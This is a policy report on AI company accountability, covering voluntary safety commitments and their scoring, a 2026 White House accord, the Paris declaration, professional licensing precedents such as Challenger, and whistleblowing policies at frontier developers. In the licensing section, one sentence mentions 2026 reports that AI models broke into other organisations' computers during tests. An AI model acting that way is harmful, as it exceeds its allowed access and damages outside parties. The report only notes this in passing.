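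*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the original text. A company received a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later.

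The results for individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information about risks with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
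| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. The promises with the least evidence mostly bring in no customers.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The three indicators were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each, and no company met all three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the companies' scores, because the average cannot exceed 20.8% when 11 companies score zero and none meets all three indicators.

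A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep the details of its security secret. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they have fewer weights to protect. But a company can say that it has an insider threat programme without explaining how it works, as Anthropic did.

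The scores also depend on judgement. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. If they had given points at random, at about the same rate as in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to count as "protecting children".

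The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. The early signatories may have scored better because they were already doing most of what they promised. The original commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so companies could argue that a particular product was not covered. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilling them, and that companies publish a progress report, for instance six months after signing.

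### Scoring the safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish frameworks describing how they would manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the 12 frameworks published by then against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

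These scores measure how much a company has promised, so a company could score badly and still keep its promises. They are low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with much older ones. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most could promise much more by copying what other companies already do.

Many of the promises leave the important decisions open. Companies write that they "may consider" pausing development, or that they will act "as appropriate", and often do not specify who makes the final decision. Several measure their own risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their frameworks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments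 when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why.

California's SB 53 gives these documents some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. That is a small sum for companies that train frontier models, and it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vaguer commitments, because a company that writes "we will pause" risks a fine if it doesn't, while one that writes "we may consider pausing" probably does not.

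### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and to stop them hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

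The board committee is the most interesting part because a board can overrule managers who would rather leave a problem alone. Committees can be more independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, which has the most obvious power to treat a broken promise as deception. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing, or had already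 promised, some of what they agreed to.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the White House's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
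| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are much easier to check than those of 2023. From January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The later steps are less definite. Each company can apparently decide what "minimum" means, and the board meeting is only an aim. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The four layers also don't include publishing the auditors' findings, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

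Outsiders have even less information about a separate voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. A White House official said in August 2026 that it was complete, but Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House accord, on 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the company Sakana AI. The US, China,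 Google and Meta appear on neither list. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the declaration and the accord.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. It also sets no common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. All the signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, though what this requires of a company depends on whether its own government has any such standards.

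The declaration deals directly with staff who raise concerns, unlike the four layers of the White House accord, but it asks less of companies than of governments. Developers only "recognize the importance" of internal governance that includes "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers". Policymakers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The governments did not say when these channels would open or which authorities would run them.

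## Professions that can discipline their members

Doctors and licensed engineers can lose the right to work in their field for breaking their professional duties, which no employer can waive. A company, by contrast, can drop its own promises, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

The law controls who may enter these professions. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, for example, nobody may take responsibility for an engineering project without a licence from the engineers' regulator. Members also owe the public a duty that outranks their duty to an employer, and engineering codes typically require them to put public safety first. In medicine, the American Medical Association considers reporting unfit colleagues an ethical obligation, and many US states require it by law (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010, *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*).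 Boards made up largely of fellow professionals judge complaints, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a surgeon's mistake was one a competent surgeon might make. These boards can end a member's career by taking away their licence.

This power changes the decision to speak up. In the invented example from the first section, an engineer stayed silent because her reasons for reporting came to 15 and her expected loss from retaliation came to 24. Suppose a board could also end her career for staying silent. The comparison becomes

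*pB* + *M* + *sD* > *qL*

Here *D* is the value she puts on her career and *s* is the chance that the board finds out about her silence and strikes her off. If *D* is 200, she reports if she thinks *s* is above 4.5%. A small risk is enough because a career is worth much more than a job. But if she believes that boards never punish silence, *s* is zero and the licence affects her decision only through her conscience.

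### The Quebec Bridge

In August 1907, engineers building a bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec City found that some of its main steel members were bending. They disagreed about the cause, and nobody on the site ordered work to stop. One of them, Norman McLure, travelled to New York to consult Theodore Cooper, the engineer with the final say on the design. On 29 August Cooper telegraphed the contractor's office in Pennsylvania, telling it to put no more load on the bridge. The order did not reach Quebec in time, and the bridge collapsed that afternoon, killing 75 workers.

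A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the contractor's chief designer. The designers had lengthened the main span but kept using weight estimates for the shorter one. In 1916 part of the replacement bridge fell too, killing 13 people. From 1919, 12 years after the first collapse, provinces across Canada passed laws regulating engineers. The delay suggests that the bridge was not the only reason.

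A licensing requirement would not have kept Cooper off the project, because he was one of the most respected bridge engineers in North America. It might have helped McLure and his colleagues on the site if it had given one of them a personal duty to stop the work and some protection for doing so.

### The BART engineers

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway around San Francisco, planned to open in 1972 with automatically controlled trains. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, doubted that the contractors were developing and testing the system properly. Unger recounts in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* that Hjortsvang wrote five memos to his superiors from 1969, and predicted in one that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours. Managers gave no significant response, and warned Blankenzee not to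 become a "troublemaker".

In late 1971 the three engineers took their concerns to a member of BART's board, who later told the press. The board voted to back the managers, ten to two by most accounts. In March 1972 the managers identified the three and dismissed them without giving written reasons.

Bruder belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers and had asked it for help before the board voted. The society investigated, concluded that the three had acted in the public interest, and sent a report to the state senate. The legislature then held its own inquiry, which broadly confirmed their concerns. In October, three weeks after the railway opened, the control system failed and a train overran a station, injuring several passengers.

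The profession helped the public more than it helped the engineers. The society was a voluntary association, not a licensing board, and BART's top managers declined to meet with it. The society considered going to court for the three engineers but never did. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a much larger body, filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit against BART. The IEEE asked the court to rule that every engineer's employment contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, so that an employer who dismisses an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract.

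The court never ruled on this argument. BART soon offered to settle, and the engineers, who had sued for $885,000, accepted a reported $75,000. They were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to managers that they had approached the board member. In 1978 an IEEE committee gave them an award and $750 each. Unger's 1973 article on the case set off the debate within the IEEE. He worked mainly from documents, and BART refused to explain the dismissals, so BART's side of the story is largely missing.

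### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that the rubber rings sealing the rockets' joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. Boisjoly had warned managers in writing six months earlier that people could die if the joint failed.

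NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to discuss it. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

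The engineers could not prove their case that evening, because the rings had also leaked on a launch in warm weather. Managers at NASA and Thiokol treated the lack of proof as a reason to launch. Staff who object to the release of an AI model will often also have grounds for concern but no proof.

A rule that only a licensed engineer could sign might have helped if a board could punish anyone who signed against the evidence. But Lund was an engineer himself, and he gave way when his company and its main customer pressed him. Most US states also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so many engineers in American industry have no board overseeing them.

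Boisjoly and McDonald both told the official inquiry what had happened, and Thiokol sidelined them. Boisjoly left the company, but McDonald regained his standing after members of Congress intervened, and he led the redesign of the joint.

### How often doctors report each other

Surveys of doctors give the best figures on whether a professional duty to report works. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,662 US doctors in 2003 and 2004 and published the results in 2007. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, summarises those results. DesRoches and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, surveyed 1,891 doctors in 2009.

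| | 2003–04 survey | 2009 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Believed doctors should report unfit colleagues | 96% agreed | 64% completely agreed |
| Reported, among those who knew of an unfit colleague | 55% had always done so | 67% had done so in the latest case |

DesRoches and colleagues rewrote questions to which almost everyone had said yes, and counted only complete agreement, so the fall from 96% to 64% does not mean that doctors' support for the duty to report fell. The two figures for behaviour are not comparable either, because a doctor who ignored one case and reported the next would count as a reporter in the later survey but not in the earlier one.

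Both surveys relied on doctors' own accounts. According to PsychiatryOnline, Campbell acknowledged that people may overstate their support for a norm and understate how often they break it, so the true reporting rates may be lower.

In the later survey, 309 doctors had known of an unfit colleague in the previous three years. Of these, 19% said they had at some point kept quiet because they thought someone else was taking care of the problem, 15% because they thought nothing would come of a report, and 12% because they feared retribution. When everyone in a hospital shares the duty to report, each person can easily assume that a colleague has already done so.

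The workplace seems to matter more than belief in the duty to report. Among doctors in hospitals and clinics, 70% completely endorsed the duty, and 76% of those who knew of a case had reported it. In practices with one or two doctors, the figures were 58% and 44%. The two groups thus differed by 12 points in belief and 32 points in behaviour. Only 63 doctors in the small practices knew of a case, so the 44% is imprecise, but the difference is plausible because a hospital usually has an office that handles such reports, while a doctor in a two-person practice may have to report a business partner.

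Doctors who trained abroad were also less likely to have reported a colleague (45%, compared with 73% of those who trained in the US). The survey could not show why, but they may have felt less secure in their jobs.

*Measuring Professionalism in Medicine and Nursing*, a European survey, found that doctors and nurses with stronger professional attitudes were more inclined to report errors and poor performance. This offers only modest support for teaching such attitudes, because people who describe themselves as professional may also describe themselves as willing to report.

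These doctors were licensed and had a duty to report under their code and, in many states, under the law. About a third still did not report the latest case. They only had to report a colleague, whereas AI staff may have to report their own managers.

### Does licensing improve conduct?

The evidence on entry requirements is mixed. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared US states and cities that began to license midwives at different times in the early 20th century, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. But *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits and found that recruits from states with stricter dentist licensing did not have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more.

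A likely explanation is that early licensing kept out untrained midwives, while every American dentist already had a degree. Like the dentists, most staff at frontier developers are already qualified, so an entrance exam would exclude few of them. The danger comes less from ignorance than from competent people working under pressure.

It is harder to establish whether the threat of discipline improves conduct. Every doctor in a state faces the same board, so there is no obvious comparison group. Boards also depend on complaints, and the surveys suggest that colleagues often don't file them.

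Professions can also discipline the wrong people. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* (2025) surveyed about 120 doctors on the reviews that US hospitals carry out when someone questions a doctor's competence. About 62% said hospitals applied the process inconsistently. One wrote that the department chair "targets enemies", and another that nobody reports the doctors who bring in the most revenue. The survey was small and recorded only the doctors' side, but an AI company would also be tempted to protect its star researchers and use the rules against its critics.

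### Biologists and dangerous research

Biology is the closest example of researchers trying to govern dangerous knowledge. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes could spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to hold off on the most dangerous experiments and to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

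The agreement had no legal force, but the following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules based on it for NIH-funded research. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental gene treatment without the required approval. He lost several NIH grants and resigned as head of his department. The NIH could not bar anyone from the profession, but withdrawing grants could do similar damage to a scientist's career.

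The pause is good evidence that researchers can hold back from work they want to do when respected peers ask them to. It is much weaker evidence that self-government prevents disasters, because the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared and the NIH later relaxed its rules. The scientists also had little commercial reason to break the pause, because most worked at universities and the biotechnology industry barely existed. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers for a similar pause, of at least six months, in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, including well-known AI researchers, but no leading company announced a pause.

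A more recent attempt, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, gives institutions and governments ten principles for writing codes of conduct for biologists. The guidelines grew out of a model code that China and Pakistan submitted to a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016, according to *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, published by the InterAcademy Partnership, which represents more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. The guidelines, which the United Nations has circulated, concentrate on deliberate misuse but describe accidental harm as equally important.

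These endorsements show that scientists from rival countries can agree on wording. No study seems to have measured whether laboratories behave differently as a result, and the guidelines leave enforcement to whoever adopts them. An international code for AI researchers could probably win similar support, but it would need a funder or regulator to act as the NIH did.

### What software engineers feel able to do

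AI developers have no licensing board to back them when they object to a decision, so they have to rely on their own bargaining power. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 about times when they had ethical concerns about their work, and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance.

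The engineers did best when the problem was a bug that the company also wanted to fix. One reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes, and it was promptly investigated. Concerns about a feature that someone had ordered were harder to resolve. An engineer working on insurance software objected to rounding location data in a way that would wrongly deny some people cover, and he suggested a fix. The client refused, his manager threatened to dismiss him, and he quit. Engineers who objected to a company's whole business often saw no point in saying so.

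Some succeeded by presenting an ethical concern as a practical one. A machine learning researcher who worried about facial recognition software persuaded managers to build a less intrusive tool by arguing that the team was understaffed. Refusal sometimes worked too. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told a manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered.

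One interviewee quoted their organisation's code of ethics while trying to stop a job-matching project, but this did not protect them. They later recalled a director saying that the aid sector was small and that their career in it was pretty much over. This informal threat resembled a licensing board's power to end a career, except that it served the employer and allowed no appeal.

Money and immigration status strongly affected what people felt able to do. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to act, while those on work visas might have to leave the country unless they quickly found another job. Resigning often achieved little, because the company could hire a replacement. One respondent thought it might have been more ethical to take the contract and do a bad job.

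Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so their results cannot show how common any of these experiences are. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, give a rough figure from a 2024 survey of 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley. They asked the developers what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a feature that could be used to watch citizens. About 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. The sample was not random and the scenario was hypothetical, so the share who would refuse at work may well be lower.

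### Whether AI researchers agree on enough

A board can strike off a surgeon who operates drunk because nearly all surgeons agree that this is wrong. AI researchers agree on much less. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 of them from summer 2024. Only 11% named malicious use as their biggest worry, and that was the most common answer. Another 4% named the alignment and control of AI systems, and 3% named threats to humanity's existence.

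Each person was asked for a single worry, so the other 97% did not necessarily dismiss such threats. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. A professional code could probably require researchers to consider catastrophic risks, but members would disagree about when the risk was high enough to stop a project.

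More than three quarters of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked at universities or research organisations, and fewer than 8% of those invited responded. Staff at frontier developers may hold different views, and those views may have changed since 2024.

Self-regulation also raises the question of whose values a profession would enforce. Selling and Strimling (2026) find in *Shaping AI from within* that AI developers' values and political outlook differ significantly from the public's. The gap looks smaller on specific harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

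### Should AI developers need a licence?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing companies that build highly capable models. Licensing the people who build them is a separate proposal, which software engineers have mostly resisted. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, arguing that the field was too immature for a licence to guarantee anything. US licensing boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. In Canada, Alberta changed its law in 2023 to let people call themselves software engineers without a licence, after technology companies complained that the restriction made it harder to recruit.

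The best argument for licensing is that it could make an engineer's refusal more effective. An engineer who resigns today may achieve nothing because someone else will do the work. If every qualified replacement had the same duty to refuse and could lose a licence for ignoring it, the company would have to deal with the objection. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that industry-wide standards like those in medicine or law could set a minimum for acceptable conduct and offer workers some protection.

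The lack of agreed standards is a serious objection. Without them, a board would either punish only obvious fraud or make up rules as it went along. It would also struggle to find independent members, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a few companies or own shares in them. A company could move work to a country that required no licence. Because professional duties usually include confidentiality, an employer might also file a complaint against an engineer who had reported it.

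Licensing could also shift blame from those who make the decisions to those who carry them out. Miklian and Hoelscher warn that leaders can avoid responsibility by blaming workers. After reports in 2026 that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, YouGov found that 56% of Britons held the company that built the system most responsible, and 14% the individual researchers or engineers. Similarly, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators.

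Licensing everyone who works on AI therefore looks hard to justify at present. A narrower rule would avoid some of the objections. The law could require a licensed person to sign each frontier model's safety report before release, and hold that person responsible for accurately reporting which tests the company ran and their results. A board could judge whether the signed account was true without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

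A company might get round this rule by finding another manager to sign, as Thiokol did before the Challenger launch. The law could make that harder by requiring the company to tell a regulator whenever a signatory refused, resigned or lost the role, and by letting the signatory explain why. Britain has a similar rule for the auditors of listed companies, who must give their reasons when they leave.

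## Reporting channels inside companies

Engineers who notice a problem usually tell someone inside the company before they tell anyone outside it. Three quarters of the people who won awards from the main US financial regulator for reporting wrongdoing had first raised it internally, according to 2021 figures in *AI Companies* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist recalls that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with had tried an official channel without success before they came to him, though he would rarely meet people for whom the official channel had worked.

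### Following one report

Suppose an engineer learns that her director let hundreds of colleagues use a new model before anyone had finished testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. She objects, and he tells her to drop it.

She first needs a way to report the problem that does not go through the director. A good channel offers several ways to report, such as a web form, a phone line and a named person, and it is open to contractors and former staff as well as employees. It lets her stay anonymous while investigators send her questions. This step fails if she has never heard of the channel or the link to it is broken. Anonymity may also protect her less than she expects. If only six people knew the tests were unfinished, the director can probably guess who complained.

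The company should then confirm that it has her report. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, explains that EU law requires organisations with 50 or more staff to run an internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days. If she hears nothing, she may conclude that nobody reads the reports. A dated receipt also helps her if the company later punishes her and denies knowing about the report.

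Next, someone who does not answer to the director decides how serious the report is and who should investigate it. One person can end the case here in minutes by calling it a difference of opinion about testing. Human resources staff may not understand what she is describing. Lawyers may understand it, but they work for the company, and the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to be especially wary of channels run by a legal department. The person sorting reports may also dismiss a second-hand one, though Kyle Welch, who has studied hotline data, argues in Security Magazine that such reports are more credible and valuable than companies used to think.

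An investigator then collects the test logs and the approval for internal use, ideally before the director knows about the complaint, and interviews the people involved. Someone has to interpret the safety test results, and most people in an AI company who can do that may work for the director or alongside him. An investigator who can hire outside experts without asking managers doesn't have to rely on them. Even careful questions can reveal who complained, because they show what the investigator already knows.

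EU law gives a company three months to tell an employee what it has done about her report. That may be reasonable for accounting fraud, but it is slow for AI. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using an early version internally. A channel for safety concerns therefore needs a way to warn whoever approves a launch that an investigation is still open. The feedback can also be too vague. If an employee reports unfinished tests and the company tells her only that it has "resolved" the matter, she cannot tell whether anyone finished them, and she may go to a regulator or a journalist to find out. A right of appeal would give her another option.

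If the director is senior, or managers reject the investigator's findings, the case should go to the board. This step fails when executives choose which cases the board sees, or when no board committee can delay a release.

Finally, the company should keep a record of the report, the decision and any correction, and check a year later whether the engineer has suffered for speaking up. The records could help it notice that three people on different teams have complained about the same director. But if lawyers handle the whole case, the company may claim that the records are legally privileged, which could keep them out of court if the engineer sues.

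### Evidence from other industries

A company can have a reporting channel on paper that fails when someone tries to use it. In *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about misconduct, much as an employee might. About a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a wrong phone number or a broken web page. His method tested only the first steps of reporting, so a company that answered him promptly might still have handled a real case badly.

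In the large study described in the first section, Stubben and Welch used records from the vendor NAVEX for 2004 to 2017 to examine whether heavier use of a hotline goes with fewer problems later. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, they counted a system as more active when more employees reported, reports contained more information, and management followed up more often.

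An increase of one standard deviation in active use of internal reporting systems was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements, according to the researchers' article for NAVEX Global. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that ranks above five sixths of the others. These figures come from an early version of the study. The published paper also linked a higher volume of reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

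These results do not establish that the hotlines prevented anything, because well-run companies may have fewer lawsuits anyway. One part of the measure, whether management follows up on reports, is close to a definition of a well-run company. Every company in the data had bought a system from the same vendor, so the study compares heavy use with light use and cannot show what happens when a company first sets up a channel.

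Lawsuits and fines are also imperfect measures of misconduct, because they cover only what outsiders discovered and pursued. An internal report can prevent a lawsuit by getting the problem fixed or by prompting managers to settle quietly with the person who complained. Stubben and Welch wrote on CLS Blue Sky Blog that a high number of reports reflects an effort by management to get ahead of problems. This is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it.

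The examples of what employees reported were theft, harassment and financial manipulation, which companies have long experience of investigating. An AI company's reporting channel could work well for expenses fraud but badly for concerns that a safety test was too short.

### OpenAI's two tracks

In October 2024, a few months after a public row over its non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy (OpenAI, 2024). The three-page Raising Concerns Policy let staff report violations of law or company policy on AI safety, along with fraud, harassment and other misconduct. They could use an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. Critics objected that the company's legal team played a large part in handling reports.

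In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the policy with a 13-page version that gives its compliance team the central role. The new policy has separate procedures for misconduct and for what it calls AI safety concerns:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional violation of AI safety policies | Unsafe model behaviour, gaps in testing, failure to follow the company's safety framework |
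| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days | No deadline |
| Update | Within 30 days, barring special circumstances | No deadline, but the person hears when the review ends |
| What staff examine | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided with enough information |
| Who else may hear of it | The board's audit committee | Senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee |
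| Check for retaliation | Possible for some cases, 30 to 45 days after closure | None specified |

The engineer's report concerns misconduct if her director knowingly broke a testing policy, but probably an AI safety concern if he misread it. She is unlikely to know which he did, yet the answer may determine whether she gets a formal investigation. OpenAI states that its review of AI safety concerns "is not considered a formal investigation".

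OpenAI's reason is that judging such concerns takes a lot of context and that people can disagree about them in good faith. That is fair for disputes about how much testing is enough, since a company could hardly investigate every employee who loses one. But it is a poor reason to treat the failure to run a test that the company's own framework required as a matter for discussion.

Managers also keep considerable control over misconduct cases. The investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome", and the audit committee hears about a case only if staff decide to notify the committee.

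AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the old policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of them, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, but found that it included no right of appeal, gave staff no way to take a case directly to the board's safety committee, and did not mention the monthly updates that California law requires for some reports. It was also unclear whether staff could enforce OpenAI's promises in court where the law did not already protect them.

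### Anthropic's narrower policy

Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy, and Anthropic did so that month. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) links to a version of the policy on Anthropic's website dated March 2026.

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers only suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. Anthropic's website describes two more routes for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest improvements.

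At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX. Kaplan would understand a technical complaint at once and could act on it, but he might be judging a decision he had approved. Complaints about the officer go to the company's president rather than an independent board member.

Because the channel is tied to the plan, it covers less when Anthropic weakens the plan. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating in early 2026 from earlier promises to pause development. An employee who thinks the company should pause can still say so in the forum, but if the plan does not require a pause, continuing development is no longer a violation that the employee can report.

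AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to check compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. No other frontier developer had publicly made such a promise. Anthropic had also informally given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, some information about use of the channel.

### What the other developers have disclosed

Google's public code of conduct lists where employees can report concerns and forbids retaliation, but the company's detailed policies are internal. When the Future of Life Institute asked in 2025 whether Google's whistleblowing policy was public, Google DeepMind said yes and pointed to the code. The institute did not accept the code as a full policy.

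Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy but does not link to it. Meta told the institute in 2026 that it was developing a separate process for AI risks, with an anonymous option. All of these reports will ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, so a complaint about a rushed model could reach the executive in charge of building it.

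xAI has published no policy. It has stated that its employees have protection when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In its answers to the 2025 survey, the only concerns it listed as covered were violations of laws and regulations, so the policy may not protect someone who reports a dangerous but legal decision.

The institute found no public whistleblowing policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on the subject. Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. In 2021, however, an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to the institute, the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager, and about three months later it dismissed the employee too, accusing her of spreading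 false information. The French developer Mistral mentions a whistleblower policy on its website but has not published it.

### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute rates each company's policy on 29 features, which it took mainly from EU law and international guidelines. It scores each feature from 0 to 10, based on public documents and the company's survey answers. The features fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. The overall score is the average of the five group averages.

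| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

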